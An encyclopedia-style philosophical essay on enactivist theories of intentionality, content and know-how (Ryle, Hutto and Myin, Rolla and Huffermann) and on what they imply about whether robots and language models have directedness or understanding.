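# Know-how, representation and understanding in artificial systems: what enactivist criteria imply for machines

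## What intentionality, content and know-how mean

Enactivism is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science according to which minds are based on skilled, embodied activity rather than inner representations of the world. The name comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch contrasted the idea with the then dominant view of the mind as a computer. Enactivists have mostly written about animals and people. Whether their account could also apply to robots and language models, and what it would imply about machine understanding if it did, depends on a few terms that philosophers use in special senses.

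A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, a robot arm picks up a cup, and a language model gives a user sound advice on how to pick one up. If the bacterium and the arm are directed at anything, the easy answers are the sugar and the cup. The model, if it is directed at anything, might be directed at cups in general, the cup the user has in mind, or nothing beyond the next word. Each can also go wrong. The bacterium can climb towards a molecule it cannot digest, the gripper can close on air, and the model can give advice that makes anyone who follows it drop the cup. An observer may count all of these as failures even if they are not failures *for* the bacterium, the arm or the model, and much of the dispute about enactivism and machines concerns that difference.

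### Directedness, content and the possibility of error

*Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition* (Schlicht and Starzak, 2019) introduces intentionality as the feature of mental states that makes them about something or directed at it. Here, the word does not mean doing something on purpose. Looking at a coffee mug and wanting one are different ways of being directed at a mug. Intentionality is puzzling because its target need not exist. A child can want to meet Santa Claus, but can't kick a ball that isn't there. Franz Brentano concluded in 1874 that intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical, and philosophers have argued ever since about how it fits into the natural world.

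A state's having content is different from its being directed at a target. Steiner (2019) separates the two in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, but many writers treat them as the same. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" have the same target, Venus, but present it differently, and a person may believe something of the one and not of the other. In the broadest sense, content is what a state or activity is assessed against. A proposition has truth conditions (what must hold for it to be true), a perception or a map has accuracy conditions, and an action has success conditions. Philosophers commonly reserve "content" for states that can be assessed for truth or accuracy. Rolla and Huffermann (2021), in *Converging enactivisms*, extend it to activities that have only success conditions, so whether all content is representational is in dispute.

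A representation is a state that stands in for something else, guides behaviour by doing so, and can be wrong about it. For example, a delivery robot steers by the floor plan in its memory, and the plan becomes wrong when somebody moves a wall. The definition has to be this demanding. Schlicht and Starzak adopt the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that if any inner state counts as a representation so long as some input activates it and it plays a part in later processing, then nearly everything counts and the claim explains nothing. They conclude that "this system represents its surroundings" should be an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false. The warning is especially relevant to neural networks, which contain a great many inner states that inputs activate.

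The possibility of error is central to intentionality, content and know-how. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so a botanist can read the age off the rings. If a bad year leaves no ring, the botanist gets the age wrong, but the rings themselves cannot be mistaken. Radical enactivists hold that nobody has explained how to get from such covariation to content, and they call this the hard problem of content. Error also helps to show what a state is directed at. When the gripper closes on the cup, the cup is both the cause of the movement and its target. When a shadow sets off the same movement, the cause is the shadow but the target is still a cup, and only then does it mean anything to say that the arm was reaching for a cup. An account of intentionality that leaves no room for such cases describes only a chain of causes. The possibility of error also introduces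 normativity, the existence of better and worse or correct and incorrect ways for a system to act, and raises the question of who or what sets the standard.

### Original and derived intentionality

A traffic sign is about the bend ahead only because people have agreed to use it that way. Its intentionality is called derived because it comes from the people who make, use and interpret the sign. Original intentionality, which some writers call intrinsic, has no outside source. Steiner quotes John Searle's view that speakers' thoughts have intentionality of their own and that speakers give it to their words.

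*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is merely faulty, and its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer. Nobody disputes that the models' sentences have at least derived intentionality, since readers of English can understand them; the question is whether there is anything more.

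The answer depends partly on what "original" requires. For Keshet, the state must be meaningful for the subject that has it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, whom Schlicht and Starzak cite, require only that a representation have its meaning independently of other representational or intentional capacities. Training might give a robot an inner state that tracks the position of cups and guides its arm without anyone interpreting that state. Such a state could arguably meet Adams and Aizawa's requirement but not Keshet's. Another option is to reject Searle's order of explanation, as Steiner does. On his account, creatures are directed at their surroundings before they have any content, and states with content emerge only within linguistic practices.

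### Knowing how and knowing that

Enactivists usually explain basic directedness by know-how, or practical ability, rather than by inner representations. The modern discussion of know-how begins with Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which argues against the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions accompanies and steers it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Teaching him a further truth about how to apply the maxims wouldn't solve the problem, because he would also need to know how to apply that truth.

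From this Ryle builds a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it from three assumptions:

- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must first contemplate it.
- Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.

If know-how consisted in knowing propositions, a chess player would have to contemplate a proposition before moving a bishop. But contemplating is also something the player does, so it would require its own know-how, and therefore another proposition to contemplate first. This regress would never end, and the player could never move the bishop. Ryle concludes that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. To act intelligently "is to do one thing in a certain manner", not to do two things, one of them in the head. He compares this to a tidy room, which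 need not contain an extra piece of furniture to account for its tidiness.

The comparison between the language model and the opponent who can recite everything has some force for the model's advice on cups. But Ryle looks for intelligence in performance and does not require a hidden mental process accompanying it, which might seem to favour any machine that performs well. He guarded against this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time but nobody calls it intelligent. On his account, an intelligent agent has to apply standards as well as satisfy them.

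Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived the view Ryle had attacked, now called intellectualism, that know-how is a species of propositional knowledge. They answer the regress by limiting its third assumption. People digest food without knowing how to digest it, so at most *intentional* actions draw on know-how. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional, and if it isn't, the regress stops at the first step. The second assumption also looks weak, because a person who turns a doorknob to leave a room acts on the knowledge that this opens the door, normally without formulating that thought. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, objects that digestion is a poor model because it merely goes on inside a person, whereas contemplation, even when unconscious, is something people do. The objection has some force, but it gives no reason to think that contemplation has to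 come before every use of knowledge. The regress seems to refute the idea that intelligent action requires contemplating a proposition first, but not the idea that know-how is knowledge of propositions.

Intellectualists argue from grammar. "Mary knows where to find a newspaper" is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where to find one. By analogy, Mary knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. An obvious counterexample is a pupil whose instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way you could swim too." The pupil believes it, jumps in and sinks. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil does not know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics object that this phrase presupposes the know-how it was meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing practical modes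 of presentation to computer programs, which break a task down into operations that the system can already execute. This makes the notion clearer, but the explanation now ends in things the system can simply do, which is close to Ryle's view.

Evidence from outside philosophy is not decisive either. The patient H.M., who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery, improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This looks like know-how gained without new propositional knowledge, since he retained no new facts about the task. But he needed the task explained again before each trial, so facts played some part in what he did.

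Rolla and Huffermann say that enactivists must side with Ryle. If all cognition is know-how, and all know-how is knowledge of propositions, then an infant's grasp has propositional content as much as an adult's judgement does, and enactivism becomes the view it set out to replace. They therefore define know-how without mentioning belief, as acting with success that is stable across varying conditions. A gymnast who knows how to do a somersault can do it on rubber, vinyl or hardwood, while a novice who lands one by luck does not yet know how.

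Enactivists don't strictly need the regress argument to work, however. It would be enough if *some* know-how, of the basic kind found in infants and simple animals, involved no propositions. Some defenders of intellectualism come close to granting this about insects. They suggest that an ant carrying food to its nest may be in a quite different psychological state from a human who knows how to do something. But this suggestion also creates a problem for enactivists, because it implies a break between simple and human minds, and most versions of enactivism hold that they are continuous.

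### Three kinds of enactivism

Autonomy-based enactivism, the original form, starts from living things, each a precarious network of processes that sustain one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, autonomy-based enactivists hold that an organism regulates its interactions with the world based on what helps or threatens its continued existence. They call this sense-making, and Varela identified it with intentionality in its minimal, biological form.

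Sensorimotor enactivism is chiefly a theory of perception. It holds that a person sees a whole tomato, and not just its facing side, because they have a practical grasp of how moving would bring the rest into view. Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, describes this grasp as non-propositional know-how that animals without language can have. His early collaborator Kevin O'Regan thinks a machine without biological life could perceive in this way.

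Radical enactivism, developed by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, holds that basic minds are directed at their surroundings without having content, and that content arises only with shared social practices such as language. Its defenders suspect that the other two schools reintroduce representation under names such as "sense-making" and "sensorimotor knowledge".

Enactivists have nonetheless taken an interest in machines. *The Embodied Mind* itself used Rodney Brooks's robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to illustrate the approach, as Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017) note in *Introduction*, their survey of the varieties of enactivism. One of the robots, Herbert, moved around the laboratory collecting empty drink cans. It ran on simple subsystems that each linked sensing to movement and could inhibit one another, with no central model of the room. Herbert shows that a machine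 can act sensibly with very little inner representation. The three schools would disagree about whether the cans mattered to Herbert.

### How current AI systems work

Unlike Herbert, current AI systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes it out rule by rule. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training. In the first stage, developers run the network on vast amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. In use, the network computes these probabilities, the software picks one continuation, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. Keshet's claim that this sampling plays no part in training is true only of the first stage. Developers generally then have the model generate answers and adjust the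 weights in favour of those that human raters prefer or an automatic check finds correct, so success at tasks, by a standard the developers choose, also shapes the model. An AI agent is a language model with tools and memory. Software carries out the commands in its output, such as running a program or searching a database, and returns the results as new input, often over many steps. A robot policy works in a faster loop, turning camera images and joint positions into movements many times a second. Developers train it on recordings of people operating the robot, or by trial and error with a numerical reward, often in simulation. Once any of these systems is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and what it picks up during a task lasts only as long as its current input, running state or stored notes.

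## Radical enactivism and directedness without content

A trained neural network has inner states that vary with things outside it, such as the position of a cup or the language of a text. Radical enactivists have the most definite view of what such states are, although they reached it by thinking about animals and people. Hutto and Myin first defended this view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they try to explain how creatures that begin without content come to have it.

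### The hard problem of content

Their argument has four steps:

1. A state has content only if it takes things to be a certain way, so that it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.
2. A scientific account of content has to build it out of things the sciences already recognize, and the only respectable notion of information they offer is covariation.
3. Covariation is not content.
4. So basic minds, which have nothing further to draw on, have no content.

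In a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson (2018) explains that "basic" cognition is all cognition that does not involve public language or other cultural symbols, which includes much of human cognition and all of a frog's. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) quotes Hutto and Myin's definition of information as covariation, on which one state of affairs carries information about another if the two occur together lawfully, or reliably enough.

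The tree rings illustrate the third step, which even opponents accept. Miłkowski, who rejects the conclusion, adds a formal reason for this step. Covariation is symmetric, so if the number of rings covaries with the tree's age, the age covaries with the number of rings. But nobody would say the age represents the rings.

The fourth step is weak because the first three show only that covariation *by itself* doesn't produce content. Something else in nature might, either alone or combined with covariation. Hutto and Myin therefore also have to argue that the other candidates fail and that basic cognition can be explained without content. Anyone who disagrees with them still has to solve the hard problem of content.

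Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Anthony Chemero make a weaker claim than Hutto and Myin. They hold that explanations of cognition can often do without representations, but that this must be established case by case. A favourite example, repeated in Rolla's *Enativismo radical* (2018), is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights rise and close the steam valve. Equations linking the weights to the speed explain the regulation completely, so nothing has to represent the speed. The example does not show whether some other system, such as a person planning a holiday, needs representations. Hutto and Myin's argument applies to every case, and Rolla and Huffermann read it as the ontological claim that mental representations do not exist in nature.

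Hutto and Myin sometimes make a weaker claim. In summary, they write that their opponents lack the theory of content they need and "are unlikely to provide" it, which is a prediction about future research more than a proof. Brooks and Chemero treat whether a given network uses representations as an open empirical question. On the stronger view, no experiment could show that it does, because anything found inside the network would be one more case of covariation, structure or function.

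### Teleosemantics and teleosemiotics

The best-known attempt to supply what covariation lacks is teleosemantics, versions of which were developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and David Papineau. It holds that a state's content depends on its biological function. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. In the same way, a state in a frog's brain that triggers a snap of the tongue might be supposed to occur when there is a fly in front of the frog. If it occurs when someone flicks a pellet past, it represents a fly that isn't there, which is possible because the state, unlike the tree rings, has a function it can fail to perform.

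Jerry Fodor objected that selection does not settle whether the frog's state represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Where frogs evolved, these were nearly always the same objects, so a frog that snapped at one snapped at the others too, and selection could not favour one description. "Darwin cares how many flies you eat", Fodor wrote, but not how you describe them. Yet only the last description fits the pellet, and a theory that doesn't determine whether the frog's state is true or false in this case hasn't yet explained its content. Noë, following Hilary Putnam, makes the same point about an animal whose ancestors lived on meat, since unspoiled meat played every part in their history that meat did.

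Hutto and Myin discuss the answer that the descriptions complement each other and the content is the whole list. They reply that the list would explain nothing. The frog's evolutionary history explains *why* it snaps at flies, while light, nerves and muscles explain *how* it does so on a given occasion. Content is not a further cause. They also deny that biological norms are norms of truth. An animal that bolts at every rustle may live longer, because running away needlessly does it little harm compared with being eaten. Yet if the state behind the bolting means "predator", it is nearly always false. A teleosemanticist can answer that the habit is useful only because there is occasionally a predator, so truth matters to the function. But the example does show that a habit can work well even when the state behind it is usually inaccurate.

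Hutto and Myin's own proposal, shared with Glenda Satne, is teleosemiotics, which keeps the selection history but drops the content. In *The natural origins of content* (2015), Hutto and Satne urge philosophers to stop assuming that intentionality always involves content. A frog is directed at flies because evolution and its own development have equipped it to deal with them successfully. This directedness is called ur-intentionality, and Hutto and Myin attribute it even to bacteria. The frog does not describe the fly to itself, accurately or inaccurately. Flies may still look a certain way to the frog, and it need not be a mere stimulus-response machine, since Hutto and Myin think behaviour can be flexible and adaptive without representations.

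On this view, the frog that snaps at a pellet has failed but has not been mistaken about anything. Hutto and Myin say that Fodor's difficulty then vanishes, because a state with a target but no description of it raises no question about which description is right. Dropping content does remove the question of how the frog describes its target, but the question of what the target is seems to remain. The frog missed if its target is food but succeeded if its target is any small moving thing, and when selection can't decide between these, radical enactivists can't say whether the frog failed. They could stipulate that the target is whatever fed the frog's ancestors, but teleosemanticists could say the same about content. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) agree with radical enactivists that basic directedness is non-representational but dispute Hutto and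 Satne's description of it.

### Explaining behaviour without content

Birdsong is a good test of whether content is dispensable. In an exchange below Hutto and Myin's online summary of their book, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson describes how a young songbird listens to an adult "tutor" and may then go months without singing. Its first attempts are like a baby's babble, but over time they match the tutor's song, unless the bird is deaf. Some neurons in a region the bird needs for this learning respond to a recording of the tutor's song while the bird is silent. Thomson concludes that the bird has stored a template of the song, and that its brain corrects its singing by the difference between the singing and the template.

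Myin accepts these findings but says that they don't require content. Hearing the tutor changed the young bird's brain, and the change later affected how it learned to sing. In Myin's view, the brain state is specific to one song but has no content about it. Thomson replies that systematic covariation is information, and that information which has the function of controlling behaviour is enough for representation, as with a map someone steers by.

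Thomson and Myin agree on the mechanism, so one may ask what they disagree about. Suppose an injury distorts the template, and the bird then learns a distorted song perfectly. Thomson can explain the failure by saying that the bird sings and hears well but its template is inaccurate. Myin can say that the template fails to correspond to the tutor's song as it should. This explains the failure equally well, but "fails to correspond as it should" is already close to "inaccurate", and it isn't obvious that the difference matters to a biologist.

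Miłkowski goes further and claims that naturalistic philosophers solved the hard problem decades ago, because none of the good theories relied on covariation alone. He adds two ingredients, structural similarity and control. A map is structurally similar to a town, so its user can work out a route without seeing the streets. Similarity alone is not enough, since anything resembles anything else in some respect. Control picks out the resemblances that matter. A lamp that can only be on or off may greatly affect what someone does if they know what it signals, while a screen full of text has little effect on what an illiterate person does. Roughly, a structure is a representation if a system uses the structure's resemblance to something else to decide what to do. Miłkowski also thinks Hutto and Myin have misplaced the burden of proof. Scientists rely on measurements without first producing a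 theory of measurement, and they can rely on representations in the same way.

Hutto and Myin argue that combining similarity, covariation and function is not enough for content. They say the combination gives a standard of success, but truth requires the special norms of language users, who "bind themselves" to standards beyond themselves, as the philosopher Huw Price puts it. Miłkowski seems to have explained content if it requires only a state whose mismatch with the world explains why an action failed, but he has not if it requires a subject who can hold itself to the truth. Hutto and Myin's requirement suits assertions well but maps less well, since a map can be out of date even if its user has never thought about truth.

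Schlicht and Starzak point out that many enactivists attribute cognitive capacities even to single cells, which have no nervous system. If basic cognition does not require a brain, and brains do not produce representations, enactivists have to explain what brains contribute in the animals that have them. Hutto and Myin answer that brains make an organism sensitive to covariations in its surroundings, sometimes in complex ways and over long stretches of time. That describes an effect of having a brain, but a neuroscientist would also want to know how brains produce this sensitivity, and talk of representation usually enters in models of that process.

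Two other enactivists, one of them Noë, think Hutto and Myin have conceded too much to their opponents. Noë argues that even if no structures inside an animal have content, it doesn't follow that the animal's experience has none. That would follow only if whatever an animal perceives must be represented inside it, which is the assumption enactivists set out to reject. Hutto and Myin could reply that they never denied that a monkey sees the sunset, but Noë doubts that their theory allows for this. They describe organisms as "set up to be set off" by things in the world, and he thinks this treats the animal as a robot.

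Thompson, who co-wrote *The Embodied Mind*, objects that the first step conflates two questions: whether there can be content without correctness conditions, and whether there can be correctness conditions without representations. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from how things appear in experience, have long said that skilled action has non-representational content. A mug appears to a thirsty person as something to grasp, and this way of appearing is neither the mug itself nor a picture of it in the head. Hutto and Myin call this use of "content" lax, because most analytic philosophers tie content to correctness. Thompson replies that what most analytic philosophers assume doesn't settle the question. The dispute is partly about the word "content", but it has consequences. If an action can succeed or fail in a way that matters to the agent, there is something to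 assess it against, which is what Rolla and Huffermann's "basic content" refers to.

### From basic minds to language

Remembering a dead friend or imagining a unicorn is directed at something that isn't there to interact with. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such tasks "representation-hungry" because they seem to require something to stand in for the missing object. According to the scaling-up objection, it is hard to see how radical enactivists could explain these tasks if mental representations do not exist in nature.

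Hutto and Myin reply that they never denied that content exists, only that it comes first. They suggest that creatures with basic minds first respond to each other and to what others are attending to, which is enough for imitation and simple social learning. They then develop public symbols with shared norms for using them, and above all the practice of making claims. Whether a claim is true depends on how things are, not on what anyone says about them. On this account, the symbols and their uses have content, but brain states never acquire it. For instance, a smell may bring back the feeling of a childhood kitchen, and this re-enactment is neither true nor false. A person who can talk may add that it was their aunt's kitchen, and that claim could be wrong.

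The order matters because the explanation would otherwise be circular. Taking part in social practices requires cognition, and cognition involves intentionality. If all intentionality involved content, content could not originate in those practices. Ur-intentionality is supposed to avoid this circularity because it has no content.

Others have tried to fill in the second step. Van den Herik (2019), in *Talking about Talking*, treats a child's first words as a way of directing other people's attention. On this account, the child becomes sensitive to content only when it learns to talk about talk, which presumably includes asking what a word means or whether what somebody said is true. Silva, Cavalcanti and Mota, in *Linguagem e enativismo* (2020), argue that the scaling-up objection wrongly assumes that words get their meaning by standing for things. They suggest that people come to have content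 by mastering which moves a practice permits or forbids, and so what follows from what.

These proposals make the sequence easier to imagine, but they leave a more general objection from Miłkowski, who charges Hutto and Myin with a double standard. He argues that truth conditions are as hard to explain for sentences as for brain states, so anyone who thinks the problem is insoluble for minds should think the same about language. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences without reducing these to anything more basic. This "relaxed naturalism" is reasonable, but their opponents can adopt it too. Neuroscientists routinely speak of representations, and a relaxed naturalist would need a reason to overrule them while deferring to anthropologists. Thompson also complains that Hutto and Myin have given "a proposal for an account" but no model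 of how social practices generate content.

Another objection is that the theory splits the mind in two. Hutto and Myin say that contentful minds differ in kind from basic ones, and describe a "kink" in an otherwise continuous history. If a cook uses a basic mind to chop onions and a contentful mind to follow the recipe, it is unclear how the two work together. In *From Deed to Word*, Moyal-Sharrock (2019) also finds it suspicious that the division separates humans from all other animals. She agrees that language is a special achievement but sees it as only a further extension of action. Vervet monkeys bark for a leopard, cough for an eagle and chutter for a snake. These calls look like simple symbols, since a bark does not resemble a leopard. Small male field crickets produce the courtship call of larger ones. Moyal-Sharrock takes this to be false representation without language, and therefore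 content by Hutto and Myin's own definition.

Rolla and Huffermann report Myin and Jasper van den Herik's reply that talk of two minds is misleading, because there is one mind that exercises different abilities. On this view, "all forms of cognition", basic or not, are exercises of "abilities, competence and know-how", and some of these abilities can develop only within social practices. The cook who learns to follow recipes has extended an ability to handle food and has not acquired a second mind to supervise the first. Content in the strict sense requires practices in which the question of truth comes up. Vervet monkeys have no such practices, although their calls can succeed or fail in helping other vervets escape.

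The reply answers the first worry well. If following a recipe is itself a skill that grew out of others, there are no two parts to connect. The reply is weaker on the animals. Their calls lack content because Myin and van den Herik reserve the word "content" for truth-telling practices, and Moyal-Sharrock could accept this usage while still asking why it marks a difference in kind. Clark and Toribio raised a harder case for radical enactivists. Before risking a conflict, rhesus macaques seem to take into account whether their opponent has groomed a high-ranking female. The grooming is over, so something absent guides the monkey, which has no language. Either basic minds can deal with absent things, in which case not all representation-hungry tasks need content, or some content comes before language. Hutto and Myin would choose the first option, since they allow basic cognition to be sensitive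 to things remote in time, but this weakens the case that language makes the decisive difference. *Keeping cognition kinky*, a later reply to Moyal-Sharrock, again defends a difference in kind.

### What follows for machines

In passages from their 2013 book that Noë quotes, Hutto and Myin cite the "great success" of Brooks's robots as evidence that a being can act intelligently without representing its surroundings, and they attribute "intelligence and cognition" to both artificial and natural agents. So they would apparently grant some cognition to Herbert, the robot that collected drink cans. Noë counts this against them, as he doubts that any robot has shown the kind of intelligence that all animals have. Neumann (2026), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, accepts that behaviour-based robots like Brooks's do not need to represent the world but argues that humans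 do, because of the nature of human memory. It is less clear whether Herbert has ur-intentionality. That requires a history that explains why its responses succeed, and engineers designed Herbert's responses, whereas a frog's evolved.

The theory's implications for trained networks have to be inferred from its argument about animals. If a pattern of activity in a robot policy tracks the position of a cup, it carries information about the cup only in the way that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, so it has no content. This remains true even if the pattern guides the arm and training favoured it for doing so, because Hutto and Myin do not think that correspondence, use and function add up to content in a frog. By their standard, experiments that probe networks for inner representations could never find content, and neither could experiments on brains. People often object to claims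 of machine understanding on the grounds that a network's inner states merely correlate with things in the world. Radical enactivists can't use this objection, because it would count equally against a frog or a person catching a ball.

Public symbols, by contrast, can have content. If a language model produces the sentence "The bridge closes at nine", the sentence is true or false because English speakers make, check and correct such claims. This content may have little to do with how the machine works. For example, a navigation robot might use a floor plan drawn by an architect, which has accuracy conditions because architects and builders use such plans to show how a building is laid out. A map that the robot compiled from its own sensors, and that nobody ever reads, would have no accuracy conditions. Yet the robot might steer equally well by either map, so the content of the architect's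 plan would make no difference to its steering.

A language model can produce sentences that people can treat as claims, but whether it could make a claim itself depends on what it takes to join the practice of making them. Hutto and Myin do not restrict this practice to humans. In a passage that Moyal-Sharrock quotes, they say that other creatures with basic minds would gain new capacities if they mastered such practices, but the creatures must have basic minds already. Rolla and Huffermann list three requirements for contentful thought on this theory: ur-intentionality, biological dispositions for social interaction, and actual immersion in a culture. A language model starts from the products of a culture, and it seems to lack the social dispositions altogether if "biological" is meant literally. It could have ur-intentionality only if training can take the place of natural selection and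 individual development. A robot policy that learned by handling objects is a better candidate for ur-intentionality, but it does not take part in making claims.

Engineers can connect a language model that chooses what to do to a policy that moves a robot arm. Such a machine would have roughly the structure that critics accuse radical enactivists of attributing to people: one part that handles sentences, another that handles objects, and an interface between them. By Myin and van den Herik's account of the human case, connecting the parts would not be enough, because the machine's use of language would have to develop from its dealings with objects and other speakers, as a child's does.

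## Rolla and Huffermann's levels of content

Hutto and Myin accept that a frog's snap at a fly can fail, but they deny that it has any content. Rolla and Huffermann think the first claim undermines the second. They argue that an action that can fail has conditions to meet, and that those conditions already amount to a very thin kind of content. Their paper is about people and other animals and does not discuss machines. But its criterion for content is know-how rather than language, so it raises the question of robots more directly than radical enactivism does.

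Rolla and Huffermann wanted to reconcile two branches of enactivism, radical enactivism and the theory of *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), in which Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher trace language back to living bodies that coordinate with each other. Huffermann and Noguez, in *Propostas enativas e a questão da continuidade entre formas de cognição*, had already compared the two branches' views on whether simple and complex cognition are continuous. Radical enactivists say that content begins with language, while *Linguistic Bodies* makes no claim about content. Both, however, explain cognition by know-how, which neither defines. Rolla and Huffermann offer a definition that both could accept and draw a conclusion about content from it.

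### From know-how to content

The argument can be set out in eight steps:

1. Know-how essentially involves acting.
2. It involves acting successfully.
3. The success must be stable, which means that it recurs across varying conditions and does not come about by luck.
4. So know-how is normative: there are better and worse ways of acting, and the agent can fail.
5. So every exercise of know-how has success conditions.
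6. All cognition, from seeing a cup to doing arithmetic, is an exercise of know-how.
7. Where there are conditions of correctness, there is content.
8. So all cognition has content, and the most basic cognition has content with success conditions only.

The second and third steps follow the pattern of propositional knowledge. Someone knows that it is raining only if it is raining and they have not just made a lucky guess. Similarly, the novice's lucky somersault does not count as know-how. But nobody expects even the gymnast to manage a somersault on rocks or under a low ceiling, so stability is always relative to some range of conditions. Rolla and Huffermann do not say what fixes that range.

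Rolla and Huffermann take the sixth step from Myin and van den Herik, and it is more ambitious than it looks. Andrade Junior and Silva (2025), in *Resenha de Rolla, Giovanni, "A mente enativa"*, a review of Rolla's later book, point to thoughts such as what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. One answer Rolla gives in the book, on behalf of radical enactivists, is that people think about absent things by handling public symbols such as words, maps and diagrams. This may explain how they do it, but it is still unclear what would count as *succeeding* at idly wondering about Waterloo. If nothing would, some cognition lacks success conditions.

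Hutto and Myin could accept the first six steps. But they reserve the word "content" for what can be true or accurate, so they disagree with Rolla and Huffermann about the seventh.

The first step rules out crediting know-how to a person who can recite the rules for a task but is systematically unable to act on them. Rolla and Huffermann also use it against Noë's sensorimotor theory, which explains perception by practical understanding. They object that someone could keep this understanding without ever exercising it. It would then be knowledge of what would happen, stored somewhere in the person, which is close to what other theorists call a representation. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing What?*, had already criticized the sensorimotor theory as too conservative. In his view, enactivism can challenge the orthodox view of the mind only if it makes sense of practical knowledge without relying on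 representations.

But ordinary know-how also persists without action. A gymnast still knows how to do a somersault while she is asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, a pianist who loses her arms. Early intellectualists said that she keeps her know-how but loses her ability. Their opponents replied that she keeps a general ability and lacks only the circumstances for using it. Rolla and Huffermann can hardly accept the first description, since it separates know-how from action. If they accept the second, know-how is a standing capacity, and something about the pianist must persist while she isn't playing. They would presumably call this a disposition and deny that it is a representation. Noë could say the same of practical understanding. The objection therefore applies only to an understanding that never had any connection with action, which Noë has little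 reason to defend.

### Three levels and a walk home

Rolla and Huffermann assume that some cognition involves representations and some involves propositions. They define each level by adding something to the one below.

| Level | Conditions | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic content | Success | The starting point: stable, successful action |
| Representational content | Accuracy | For instance, isomorphism with a target |
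| Propositional content | Truth | For instance, syntax or generality |

Two structures are isomorphic if their parts correspond one to one and the relations among the parts match. A thought has generality if its elements can be recombined. For example, anyone who understands "the school is north of the bakery" also understands "the bakery is north of the school".

Suppose a woman walks home from the station every evening. She turns at the bakery and crosses where the traffic is light, usually without thinking about either. Rain, darkness and minor roadworks don't stop her. The success condition of her walk is getting home, so she fails if she absent-mindedly walks to the house she moved out of last year. This description doesn't require a map in her head. Rolla and Huffermann even hold that knowing a place, in the sense of being acquainted with it, ultimately reduces to know-how, so knowing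 the neighbourhood would roughly mean being able to get around in it.

A closed road then forces her to use a paper map. Its lines meet where the streets meet, which makes a second kind of error possible. If the map shows a footbridge that a flood has carried away, it is inaccurate even if she never needs the bridge. Since the map is on paper, this level does not commit Rolla and Huffermann to representations in the head. Hutto and Myin, who hold that only public symbols have representational content, could agree so far. The scheme doesn't settle whether a layout she had memorized would also count.

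A visitor then asks her the way, and she says, "The second street after the bakery leads to the river." Her sentence is true or false, whereas a map can be more or less accurate. She could also rearrange its words to ask whether the street leads to the river, deny that it does, or say what would follow if it did. She couldn't do any of this with only a map of the streets. Rolla (2017), in *Contentless basic minds and perceptual knowledge*, contrasts conceptual abilities, which are general in this way, with embodied abilities, which depend heavily on the situation. For example, someone who can walk home from the station may not be able to find the way back.

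Reading a map and giving directions are also skills that people can exercise well or badly. The woman therefore still exercises know-how when she begins to use symbols, which is the continuity that Rolla and Huffermann want.

### Internal norms and shared know-how

Rolla and Huffermann hold that the right way to do something depends on the agent's goals, body, preferences and circumstances. The right way to climb a wall, for example, may differ between a tall climber and a short one. Rolla and Huffermann also call these norms *internal*, meaning that the agent is sensitive to them and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, so they are more than criteria that an observer applies from outside.

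Weightlifting is an example, although Rolla, in *Self-knowledge from Resistance Training*, uses it to make a point about self-knowledge. A weight becomes harder to lift with each repetition, until the muscles can no longer raise it with good technique. An experienced lifter feels this point approaching and stops. A beginner may keep lifting by using the wrong muscles. A trainer can see this mistake, but the beginner is not yet sensitive to it.

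"Internal" can also have a stronger sense, which concerns where norms come from as well as whether the agent responds to them. Rolla and Huffermann quote the view in *Linguistic Bodies* that organisms "follow purposes and norms that are their own". A translator may be very sensitive to a publisher's house style that she thinks is silly. The norm is internal in the weaker sense, because she responds to it, but it is still the publisher's. The two senses usually go together in organisms, so Rolla and Huffermann don't need to separate them. A machine's norms could easily be internal only in the weaker sense, because training might make it sensitive to a standard that its developers chose. Rolla and Huffermann's definition of know-how requires only the weaker sense, and they rely on the biological theory in *Linguistic Bodies* for the stronger one. According to *Enactivism and Normativity*, accounting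 for norms without reducing them too far remains a challenge for enactivists.

Internal norms are not private, however. Rolla and Huffermann argue that know-how is shared with others both *diachronically* (over time) and *synchronically* (in the present).

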